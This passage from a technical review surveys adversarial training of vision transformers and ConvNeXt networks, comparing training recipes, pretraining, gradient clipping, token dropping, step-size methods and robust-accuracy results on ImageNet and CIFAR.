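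dₖ = ( L(x + δₖ) − L(x + δ₂₀₀) ) / L(x + δ₂₀₀).

If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, d₁ is −0.1, so the one-step attack is nearly as strong as the 200-step attack. Against an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation, one step was much weaker than 200. With light augmentation and larger weight decay, one step came closer to the strength of 200 than it did against ResNet-50. Training a network only on weak attacks does little to make it robust to strong ones. But the causation could also run the other way, because a network that is already robust may have a smoother loss that is easier to raise in one step.

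Attention can also weaken the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in undefended ViTs the gradient through the attention weights is much smaller than the gradient through the values. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) traces part of the problem to rounding. If a token's score is more than about 104 below the highest, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its softmax weight to zero, and the gradient through that weight disappears. The paper's remedy is to rescale the attention during the attack. This made attacks on ViT-B/16 up to 2.2 points stronger on CIFAR-10, and using it every few epochs in adversarial training improved on existing methods by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Both effects are much smaller than those of augmentation.

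A third explanation is that transformers normally need heavy augmentation to make up for their weak built-in assumptions about images, but adversarial training limits how much can be used. This can't be the full explanation, because ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, collapsed to 0.08% accuracy when Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained it with the standard recipe.

### The light recipe

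Debenedetti and colleagues changed three things:

- The radius rises linearly from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs.
- Augmentation consists only of random crops, flips and colour changes.
- The weight decay in AdamW, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is 0.5 instead of 0.05.

They found these settings by training 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes, mostly XCiTs with three million parameters, and testing them with the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Warming up the radius over 20 epochs raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%. They then tried all 16 combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. Using none of them instead of all four raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 39.2% and clean accuracy from 56.6% to 66.8%. The larger weight decay raised robust accuracy to 42.0%.

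On the full ImageNet, they added the changes to XCiT-S12 one at a time. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 4/255, in percent.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| With radius warm-up | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| With larger weight decay as well | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. The order of the steps matters when interpreting the other gains, since weight decay came last and may help only because the network has lost the regularizing effect of augmentation. Putting random erasing back lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points. In normal training, the standard recipe did better, giving XCiT-S12 a clean accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 79.0% for light augmentation and larger weight decay.

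The recipe also helped other networks, though by very different amounts:

| Model | How it mixes positions | Standard recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Attention between channels, local convolution | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | Attention between tokens | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Average pooling | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Depthwise convolution | 0.08 | 44.44 |

PoolFormer used the old weight decay because it collapsed with the larger one. Its mixing step has no learnable weights, yet its robust accuracy is only about three points below that of DeiT-S, so attention between tokens contributes at most a modest amount here. ConvNeXt-T did better than either transformer. DeiT-S, which had earlier tied with the GELU ResNet-50, now beat it by 2.4 points, but nobody had searched for a better ResNet recipe in the same way.

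DeiT-S also reached 32.7% with the standard recipe, under which Bai and colleagues' version had collapsed. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that their model avoided the collapse because they warmed up the learning rate over ten epochs instead of five.

The light recipe outperforms the standard one against ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞ perturbations. XCiT-S12, trained and tested against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 3.0, reached 29.4% robust accuracy with the standard recipe and 39.9% with the light one.

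Larger models needed a stronger training attack. With one-step attacks in training, XCiT-M12 (46 million parameters) reached 45.2% robust accuracy, while XCiT-L12 (104 million) reached 43.8%. The larger model scored slightly higher when evaluated with ten-step PGD, at 52.2% against 51.5%, so that evaluation did not reveal the problem. With two attack steps in training, XCiT-L12 reached 47.6%, more than nine points above the best ImageNet model then on RobustBench, a WideResNet-50-2 with 68 million parameters.

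The gains are unlikely to come from gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack did not fool XCiT on any image that had survived AutoAttack's other attacks. XCiT's robust accuracy also fell steadily towards zero as the perturbation radius grew to 16/255.

### Pretrained weights, clipping and random dropping

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) took networks that others had trained normally on ImageNet and adversarially trained them for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ten-step PGD at 8/255.

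Pretraining raised robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points on average. A ViT-B that started from random weights reached a robust accuracy of only about 30% even on its CIFAR-10 training images, so it was underfitting. Weights from ImageNet-21k, which has roughly ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet, were no better than those from the standard ImageNet.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar need for pretraining with XCiT-S12, although their initial weights came from adversarial training on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 39.5% from scratch, 47.9% with generated training images and 56.1% when it started from the ImageNet weights. A WideResNet also pretrained on ImageNet reached 54.9%.

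The second part of the recipe by Mo and colleagues is gradient clipping. Before each weight update, it shortens the gradient g if its length exceeds one:

g ← g · min(1, 1/‖g‖₂).

Gradient clipping with a maximum length of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 50 to length 1 but keeps its direction. Without clipping, ViT-B's gradients exploded at the start of training, and both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3%. Swin-B trained successfully without clipping and gained only 0.4 points from it. Clipping made almost no difference to the two CNNs.

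Mo and colleagues also make the attack weaker at first. Attention random dropping affects how the attack computes its gradient. An attention layer with its shortcut outputs z′ = A(z) + z, so the gradient passes through it as

∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂z′ · (u · ∂A/∂z + 1).

Normally u is 1, but the method sets it to 0 with probability p, independently for each layer, so that only the shortcut carries the gradient back. Perturbation random masking instead removes the perturbation from a randomly chosen share of patches at each attack step. Both p and the masked share fall linearly from one to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which adversarial training continues as usual. The two methods therefore closely resemble the radius warm-up and Bai and colleagues' gradual increase in augmentation.

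The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, before and after adding both methods.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06 → 50.03 | 67.0 → 69.6 |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 → 45.99 | 53.8 → 63.0 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 → 47.50 | 74.6 → 76.2 |
| ConViT-S | 30.60 → 48.85 | 61.6 → 67.6 |

ConViT is a ViT whose attention begins with a bias towards neighbouring patches. Its gain on CIFAR-10 is large because the run it improved on had gone badly, reaching only 54% clean accuracy. Elsewhere on CIFAR-10 the gains are one or two points, and the dropping method on its own lowered Swin-B's score by 2.5 points. Mo and colleagues chose the best warm-up length for each model and report no repeated runs, so gains of a point could come from that choice or from chance. The Imagenette scores are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test set of 500 images, where the sampling error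 would be about two points.

The comparison with CNNs came out differently on the two datasets:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | WideResNet-50-2 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.0 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Imagenette | 61.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 73.8 |

Mo and colleagues attribute the reversal to resolution, since transformers usually train on larger images than CIFAR-10's. Another possible cause is that Imagenette's ten classes are among the thousand that the networks had already learned in pretraining. Mo and colleagues avoided leakage by using an older version of the dataset, whose test images were not in the pretraining data. But familiar classes are still easier to recognize, so the result is little evidence about robustness on unfamiliar ones. The CNNs also had ImageNet weights, but they were trained with a default recipe, while the transformers used one that Mo and colleagues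 had tuned for them.

Transformers compared less favourably with convolutional networks when trained for ten epochs on the full ImageNet. Swin-B reached 38.6% with the two warm-up methods and 37.9% without them, practically the same as WideResNet-50-2 at 38.1%. ViT-B gained more from the methods, rising from 28.8% to 34.6%, but remained behind both.

### The disagreement over augmentation and optimizers

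By the end of 2022, the advice on augmentation conflicted. Bai and colleagues recommended heavy augmentation with a gradual start, because DeiT-S had done worse without it. With the same architecture and training setup, Debenedetti and colleagues got 37.9% using light augmentation and larger weight decay, compared with 35.5% for Bai and colleagues. They point out that Bai and colleagues had removed the augmentation without increasing the weight decay, which may have left DeiT-S with too little regularization.

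Mo and colleagues recommended moderate data augmentation. CutMix and MixUp raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B from 48.3% to 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 67.0% on Imagenette, while RandAugment lowered it. Their networks started from pretrained weights, so they could cope with harder images, and then trained on far fewer images than ImageNet has, so they benefited more from variety. Singh and colleagues largely settled the question in 2023 by showing that heavy augmentation helps on ImageNet if adversarial training starts from normally trained weights.

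The evidence on optimizers conflicts in a similar way. Mo and colleagues recommend SGD, with tenfold cuts to the learning rate near the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the best SGD run beat the best AdamW run by 2.3 points for ViT-B and 1.7 for Swin-B. On Imagenette, the gap was 2.2 points for Swin-B but only 0.2 for ViT-B. Swin-B collapsed on both datasets when trained with AdamW and the same kind of stepwise schedule. However, Mo and colleagues report only one learning rate and one weight decay for AdamW, so better settings might have closed the gap.

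Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had found that SGD worked poorly for a DeiT-S trained on ImageNet from scratch. The starting weights may again explain the disagreement, because the differences in gradient size that favour AdamW may be greatest early in training. Debenedetti and colleagues used AdamW and did not test SGD. There is thus no good evidence that either optimizer is better for robustness in general.

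### Dropping tokens to save time

Adversarial training of transformers is also slow. In Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, ViT-B needed 86 hours on ImageNet even with one-step attacks, while ResNet-50 needed 14. For p tokens of width d, one transformer layer costs about

12pd² + 2p²d

operations. The second term, which comes from comparing all pairs of tokens, is only about 4% of the total for ViT-B with 196 tokens. The cost is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens, and dropping some of them saves nearly the same share of the computation.

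Wu and colleagues use attention to choose which tokens to drop during training. In each layer, they add up the attention that every token receives from the others, keep the 90% with the highest totals and always retain the class token. After eleven cuts, the last of ViT-B's twelve layers processes 31% of the tokens, and the whole network needs about 40% less computation. At test time, no tokens are dropped. Wu and colleagues argue that tokens receiving little attention mostly show background and hardly affect the gradient, so the training attack stays strong.

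The table gives results for models trained and tested at 4/255. Robust accuracy is under 100-step PGD, in percent.

| Model | Tokens dropped | Training hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 86 | 65.2 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B | At random | 55 | 61.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-B | By attention | 56 | 67.9 | 34.8 |
| ViT-S | None | 47 | 66.9 | 33.8 |
| ViT-S | At random | 33 | 60.2 | 28.9 |
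| ViT-S | By attention | 32 | 66.1 | 33.4 |

Attention-guided dropping cut training time by about a third with little or no loss of accuracy. The random baseline discards 40% of the patches at the input, whereas the guided method passes all of them to the first layer, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the attention scores. A baseline that dropped patches at random layer by layer would show how much the scores contribute. Dropping enough patches to cut computation by 60% lowered the robust accuracy of ViT-Tiny from 31.2% to 28.1%.

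The study also found, unexpectedly, that dropping tokens stabilized one-step training of a ViT. Without dropping, robust accuracy occasionally fell to zero. Ordinary dropout after the attention layers also prevented this, but it didn't save time. The instability may explain why larger models were not always more robust. For example, CaiT-S36, a deep variant of DeiT with 68 million parameters, scored lower than a version with 17 million.

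Wu and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but their CNN baselines are weak. Their ResNet-50 reached 30.1% robust accuracy, about ten points below Bai and colleagues' GELU version under the same number of PGD steps. Their transformers also followed the DeiT schedule, so the light recipe might have improved them. The main result, the saving in time, probably isn't an artefact of testing with PGD, because the two versions of ViT-B ranked the same way under four other attacks, including Square Attack.

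### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The sudden failure that Wu and colleagues saw is called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the exact one-step perturbation used in training but still fails against PGD. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed step size encourages this, because the network only has to lower the loss at one distance from each image. They therefore adapt the step size to the curvature of the loss.

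Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, p the signs of its entries and g′ the gradient after the step. SORA computes

v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ and α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) ),

and uses the maximum step α_max if v is one or more. On a perfectly linear loss, the two gradients are equal and v is 1. The bigger the curvature along the step, the more v differs from 1. At a radius of 8/255, α_max is 16/255 and α₀ is about 5/255. A v of 0.9 gives the maximum step, while a v of 0.5 gives about 10/255. Each pixel value then gets its own random step size between zero and α*.

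The method adds almost no computation, because backpropagation for the weight update also yields g′. SORA averages v over recent batches and applies the average to the next batch. An ablation tested a small ResNet trained on PathMNIST, a set of tiny images of bowel tissue. Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation lowered it by 0.2 points.

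Teymourian and colleagues also trained a ViT-S from scratch on small images. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| SORA | 21.7 | 8.3 | 25.7 |
| Two-step PGD | 22.2 | 8.6 | 43.1 |

On the CIFAR datasets, plain FGSM did not cause catastrophic overfitting, so SORA had none to prevent. All the CIFAR scores are low, which fits the finding by Mo and colleagues that ViTs underfit small datasets without pretraining. On PathMNIST, the FGSM-trained ViT classified 82.4% of images correctly under FGSM but only 57.0% of clean ones, a clear sign of catastrophic overfitting. SORA avoided this and did better than every other one-step method. However, two-step PGD was 17 points better than SORA and needs only three passes through the network per update instead of two.

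Teymourian and colleagues suggest that ViTs are less prone to catastrophic overfitting than ResNets, because the two gradients stayed almost parallel during ViT training. The PathMNIST result and the failed ImageNet runs of Wu and colleagues show that it can still happen in ViTs. SORA has not been tested on transformers at ImageNet scale, so a second attack step is the safer choice, as it was for XCiT-L12.

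### A theory of benign overfitting

Overfitting does not always harm a network. In benign overfitting, the network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that this can happen in an adversarially trained model with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer:

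f(X) = (1/M) Σₗ softmax( xₗᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ ) X W_V w_O.

Here X holds M tokens xₗ of dimension d. Training adjusts the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V but not the output weights w_O. In each artificial image, one token is a signal, either μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the others are random noise. Both signals have norm ‖μ‖. The attacker may move each token by a distance of up to τ.

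The main condition links the number of training images N to the signal-to-noise ratio:

N · SNR² ≥ a constant, where SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

and σ is the noise level. Doubling the ratio therefore helps as much as having four times as many images. If the condition holds and the model is large enough, the outcome depends on τ:

- **Small τ**, up to about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the query length: attention learns to pick out the signal, much as in normal training.
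- **Moderate τ**, above that but still below ‖μ‖: attention stays almost uniform, and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still succeed, but it needs a higher N · SNR² and M times as many training steps.
- **Large τ**, at least ‖μ‖: the attacker can erase the signal token completely, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, the robust test error is at most

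exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. An attacker who can move a token by half the signal's length reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack.

The experiments used 2 to 22 artificial training images with 16 tokens each. Both clean and robust accuracy rose from low to high roughly where N · SNR² crossed a constant, as the theorem predicts. The same boundary appeared for a small ViT on handwritten digits with added noise, and the paper reports consistent results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and for a ViT-Base.

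Unlike the networks in the other studies, the theorem's model has no shortcuts or normalization. Nobody knows the length of the "signal" in a photograph either, so it's unclear which case ε = 4/255 belongs to. The moderate case doesn't seem to describe ImageNet models, since attention in Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-B concentrated on the main object. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, a 2026 paper proposing a two-stage training method, also reports that attention in such models focuses on meaningful parts of objects. The theory doesn't settle the dispute over augmentation either. According to the paper that presents the theorem, adding noisy copies of images raises N but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

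The table lists the main choices with the evidence for each. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

| Choice | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Light augmentation | +9.4 | XCiT-S12 from scratch, ImageNet, 4/255 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | +3.0 | The same, after lightening augmentation |
| Radius warm-up | +0.7 | The same, with heavy augmentation |
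| Normally pretrained weights | About +16 | ViT-B, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| Gradient clipping | From 10.0% to 48.3% | Pretrained ViT-B, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| SGD instead of AdamW | +2.3 | Pretrained ViT-B, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| Attention dropping and perturbation masking | +5.8 | Pretrained ViT-B, ten epochs on ImageNet, 4/255 |
| Dropping tokens by attention | 35% less time, no loss under PGD | ViT-B, one-step training on ImageNet, 4/255 |
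| SORA instead of FGSM | +17.7, but no gain on CIFAR | ViT-S from scratch, PathMNIST, 8/255 |

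## ConvNeXt under adversarial training, 2022 to 2023

ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was the most robust small model in Debenedetti and colleagues' comparison of training recipes, with 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues had trained with GELU reached 35.5%. Neither network uses attention, so attention can't explain the nine-point gap. The gap could come from the training recipe or the architecture, since the two groups used different recipes and the networks differ in almost every part.

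### How ConvNeXt differs from ResNet

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of the transformers' lead in clean accuracy came from attention. They started from a ResNet-50 and added Swin's features one at a time, except for attention. After each change they retrained the network on ImageNet for 300 epochs with a DeiT-style recipe. The figures are clean accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs in every row except the first.

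| Network after each change | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its classic recipe | 76.1 |
| DeiT-style recipe | 78.8 |
| 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in the four stages instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 79.4 |
| Patch stem | 79.5 |
| Depthwise filters and 1.5 times as many channels | 80.5 |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle instead of narrow | 80.6 |
| Depthwise filters at the start of each block | 79.9 |
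| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6 |
| One activation function per block | 81.3 |
| One normalization per block | 81.4 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for reducing the resolution | 82.0 |

The final network, ConvNeXt-T, has 28.6 million parameters and slightly higher clean accuracy than the Swin of the same size, which reaches 81.3%. The new training recipe helped more than any single change to the architecture.

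The patch stem replaces ResNet's overlapping 7×7 filters and pooling step. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, but they are 4×4 pixels instead of 16×16, so the first stage still works on a fine grid of 56×56 positions.

A depthwise filter operates on only one channel. An ordinary 3×3 layer with 96 input and 96 output channels has 3 × 3 × 96 × 96 = 82,944 weights, while a 7×7 depthwise layer has 7 × 7 × 96 = 4,704. This saving makes the large filters practical. An ordinary convolution mixes between positions and between channels in one step, while the depthwise design separates the two, as transformers do.

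A finished ConvNeXt block computes

y = x + γ ⊙ W₂ · GELU( W₁ · LN( D(x) ) ).

D is the depthwise convolution and LN is layer normalization. In the first stage, W₁ widens each position from 96 values to 384, and W₂ narrows it back to 96. The factor γ, called layer scale, multiplies each channel by a learned number that starts at one millionth, so an untrained block hardly changes its input. The block has one normalization and one activation function, compared with three of each in a ResNet-50 block.

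Liu and colleagues also built an isotropic ConvNeXt, which is laid out like a ViT but uses depthwise convolution instead of attention. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and keeps a 14×14 grid throughout. The small version has 18 blocks instead of ViT-S's 12, to match its 22 million parameters. Its clean accuracy was 79.7%, against 79.8% for ViT-S. Liu and colleagues tested robustness only on unusual images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, so the effect of these changes on robustness to adversarial attacks was still unknown.

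### Which changes improve robustness

Croce and Hein repeated the conversion with adversarial training in the same 2022 paper as their search for the best patch positions. They trained each intermediate network normally and then adversarially for 16 epochs, using a one-step attack at 4/255. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images by running the adaptive-step PGD from AutoAttack with two losses. In the table, each row that begins with "then" adds a change to the row above it.

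| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 |
| ResNet-50 with a patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| Then depthwise filters and more channels | 64.6 | 35.0 |
| Then 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks | 66.3 | 35.5 |
| Then blocks that are wide in the middle | 66.0 | 33.3 |
| Then fewer activations and normalizations | 64.6 | 31.5 |
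| Then layer normalization | 62.6 | 34.0 |
| Then separate layers for reducing the resolution | 64.1 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T without layer scale | 65.2 | 36.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 |

The whole conversion raised robust accuracy by 9.8 points. The patch stem and GELU together added 5.3 of these, although GELU alone added only 1.5 and the patch stem alone lowered accuracy by 0.7. Depthwise filters and the extra channels brought the total gain to 6.9 points. The remaining changes partly offset one another and added about three points overall. The table has no separate row for the 7×7 filters, so their effect is probably part of the two-point difference between the last intermediate network and ConvNeXt-T without layer scale.

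The two changes that most improve robustness under adversarial training, the patch stem and GELU, raised clean accuracy in normal training by only 0.15 and 0.05 points. Removing activations and normalizations raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points in normal training but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points under adversarial training. A designer who kept only the changes that improve clean accuracy could easily have missed the patch stem and GELU.

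Most of the individual steps are too small to trust, because the sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points and Croce and Hein trained each network only once. The small effect of GELU also conflicts with the result of Bai and colleagues, who gained 9.1 points from it in an otherwise unchanged ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with SGD from random weights, whereas Croce and Hein trained for 16 epochs with AdamW, starting from the weights of normally trained networks. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

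A longer experiment confirms the main result. Croce and Hein trained three of the networks adversarially for 100 epochs:

- ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7%.
- The same network with a patch stem, depthwise filters and more channels reached 44.0%.
- ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%.

Since the first network already had GELU, the patch stem and depthwise filters account for 7.3 of the 9.5 points. On the same images, Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S had 35.6% accuracy and Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S had 41.7%, so a ResNet with a few changes was more robust than both transformers. The attacks used in training differed slightly, though. One-step training led to catastrophic overfitting in the modified ResNet and in ConvNeXt, so Croce and Hein used up to three attack steps for the modified ResNet and two for ConvNeXt. They also used two steps for the plain ResNet, to match ConvNeXt.

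### The same changes on unusual images

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) answered yes in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, but they tested undefended models on corrupted, stylized and otherwise unusual images. They used no gradient-based attacks or adversarial training. Their closest test to an adversarial attack was ImageNet-A, which contains difficult but unaltered photographs.

They gave several ResNet variants 16-pixel patches, depthwise filters of up to 11×11, and fewer activations and normalizations, and trained all the models with DeiT's recipe. One of the resulting networks correctly classified 45.9% of ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions), compared with 41.9% for DeiT-S and 39.2% for ResNet-50. It also beat DeiT-S on sketches and stylized images, and narrowly on corrupted ones. Repeated runs differed by well under a percentage point. DeiT-S scored higher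 on ImageNet-A, with 19.9% against 12.3%, although larger test images narrowed the gap.

This is good evidence against Bai and colleagues' view that self-attention explains the transformers' advantage on unusual images, and it agrees with what Pinto and colleagues found for ConvNeXt. It does not reliably predict robustness to attacks, because the same components can have opposite effects in the two settings. In Croce and Hein's ablation, removing activations and normalizations improved accuracy on unusual images but lowered robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues got better results on corrupted images with a patch stem than with a convolutional one, but convolutional stems usually do better under adversarial training.

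### A stronger recipe for both families

The ablation by Croce and Hein compared ConvNeXt with ResNet. A year later, Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with ViT, training both with the same recipe. They used a perturbation size of 4/255, two steps of adaptive-step PGD and the AdamW optimizer, and tested with the full AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. To avoid favouring the test set, they chose each run's best checkpoint using 4,000 other images. The project took about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours.

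They began with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, using only random crops as augmentation, and then improved the recipe in three steps. These are the robust accuracies for models with patch stems:

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Normally trained weights at the start | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
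| Heavy augmentation as well | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Clean accuracy rose too, from 64.0% to 72.4% for ConvNeXt-T and from 61.5% to 69.2% for ViT-S.

Starting from normally trained weights helped all three networks, and the isotropic ones most. The weights came from training on ImageNet itself, so the gain required no extra data. Weights from the larger ImageNet-21k were no better, raising ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 0.2 points after 50 epochs and lowering it by 0.3 after 300.

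Good starting weights also made heavy augmentation usable. Training a ConvNeXt with it from random weights failed for Singh and colleagues, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. When training started from normally trained weights, heavy augmentation improved ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points and ViT-S by 0.1. The isotropic networks improved only when training was six times longer, which Singh and colleagues attribute to harder images taking longer to learn from. But they report no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the ViT's later gain could come from the extra epochs alone.

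In the light recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues gained three points by raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5. But when Singh and colleagues did the same with a ConvNeXt-T that had a convolutional stem, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. The two groups used different augmentation and starting weights, and strong weight decay may do more harm to weights that are already good.

Part of the improvement over earlier work also comes from more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% with 220 passes through the network per training image, counting both attack steps and weight updates. Singh and colleagues reached 46.5% with 150 passes, over 50 epochs, and 48.6% with 900. These counts leave out the normal training that produced the starting weights, which took another 300 epochs for ConvNeXt-T. Those weights are free to download for standard architectures, but anyone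 who designs a new architecture has to do that training first.

### Attention, convolution and layout

The last row of the table is the most informative comparison of attention and convolution in this literature. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S have the same patches, the same 14×14 grid, the same 384 channels and almost the same number of parameters, so they differ mainly in the token mixer. ViT-S reached 44.0% and isotropic ConvNeXt-S 44.2%, a difference well within the sampling error of about 0.7 points. The two networks stayed within 0.7 points of each other at every step, so the match is not specific to one recipe.

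ConvNeXt-T uses the same token mixer as isotropic ConvNeXt-S but reduces the resolution in stages. It reached 48.6% and beat the isotropic version by 2.7 to 8.0 points across the four recipes. So with patch stems, replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference, and the gain came with the hierarchical layout.

The two mixers may have nearly tied partly because they differ less here than their names suggest. On a grid of 16-pixel patches, a 7×7 filter spans 112 pixels, half the width of the image. After five of the network's 18 blocks, information can travel between any two patches. In the first stage of ConvNeXt-T, where patches are 4 pixels wide, the same filter spans only 28 pixels.

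The experiment can't separate the effects of the differences grouped under "hierarchical layout". Compared with isotropic ConvNeXt-S, ConvNeXt-T has smaller patches, a finer grid in its early stages and more channels in its late ones. It has 28% more parameters, although both models need about the same computation per image. It starts from better weights, with a clean accuracy of 82.1% instead of 79.7% after normal training. It also uses layer scale, which ConvNeXt's designers left out of the small isotropic version and which added 1.4 points in Croce and Hein's ablation.

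The tie between attention and convolution also depends on the stem. With convolutional stems, ViT-S reached 48.1%, compared with 45.9% for ConvNeXt-S in the same isotropic layout. The hierarchical ConvNeXt-T reached 49.5%, only 1.4 points above ViT-S.

### Testing on larger images

Image size at test time also affects the comparison. Singh and colleagues trained all their models on 224×224-pixel images and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384. Every model was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. Larger images give the attacker more values to change (196,608 at 256×256, compared with 150,528 at 224×224), and each may still move by four levels. But larger images also raise clean accuracy in most cases, and up to a point this outweighs the stronger attack.

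| Model with patch stem | Best size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 72.4 | 49.4 | +0.8 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 288 | 71.2 | 46.4 | +2.2 |
| ViT-S | 256 | 69.9 | 44.2 | +0.2 |

When each network is tested at its best input size, isotropic ConvNeXt-S leads ViT-S by 2.2 points. The ViT may gain less from larger inputs because, unlike a convolution, it must stretch its position embeddings over a larger grid than it saw in training. Attention leads with a convolutional stem at the normal input size, while convolution leads with a patch stem at the best size, so neither has a consistent advantage. ConvNeXt-T leads in both cases.

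Larger images help less as the attack radius grows. For the largest ConvNeXt in the study, going from 224 to 288 pixels raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points at a radius of 2/255 and by 1.1 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.6 at 8/255. At 8/255 the best size was 256 pixels, which gained 0.6 points over 224. Image size alone can therefore account for a difference of a point or two between published results.

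### Base-size models and the ARES benchmark

ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B differ by only 2% in parameter count (86.6 million and 88.6 million), so comparing them helps test whether ConvNeXt's lead is due only to having more parameters. After 50 epochs of Singh and colleagues' recipe with patch stems, ViT-B reached 50.0% and ConvNeXt-B 54.3%. This 4.3-point gap is smaller than the 7.3-point gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T after the same training, so parameter count may explain some of the lead at the small size, but not all of it.

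Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to train Swin, which would have completed the comparison because it combines attention with a hierarchical layout. Two other groups trained it. One set of checkpoints comes from *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models. The other comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), whose *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* introduced the ARES-Bench benchmark. They evaluated 55 ImageNet models. They trained ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins adversarially themselves, using three-step PGD at 4/255.

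Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack on models from both groups, using the same 5,000 images they used for their own models. The rows below come from *EasyRobust*, Singh and colleagues, and ARES-Bench, in that order.

| Adversarial training | ViT-B (isotropic, attention) | Swin-B (hierarchical, attention) | ConvNeXt-B (hierarchical, convolution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs, three attack steps | 43.0 | 48.1 | – |
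| 50 epochs, two attack steps | 50.0 | – | 54.3 |
| 300 epochs, three attack steps | 49.7 (on other images) | 56.2 | 55.8 |

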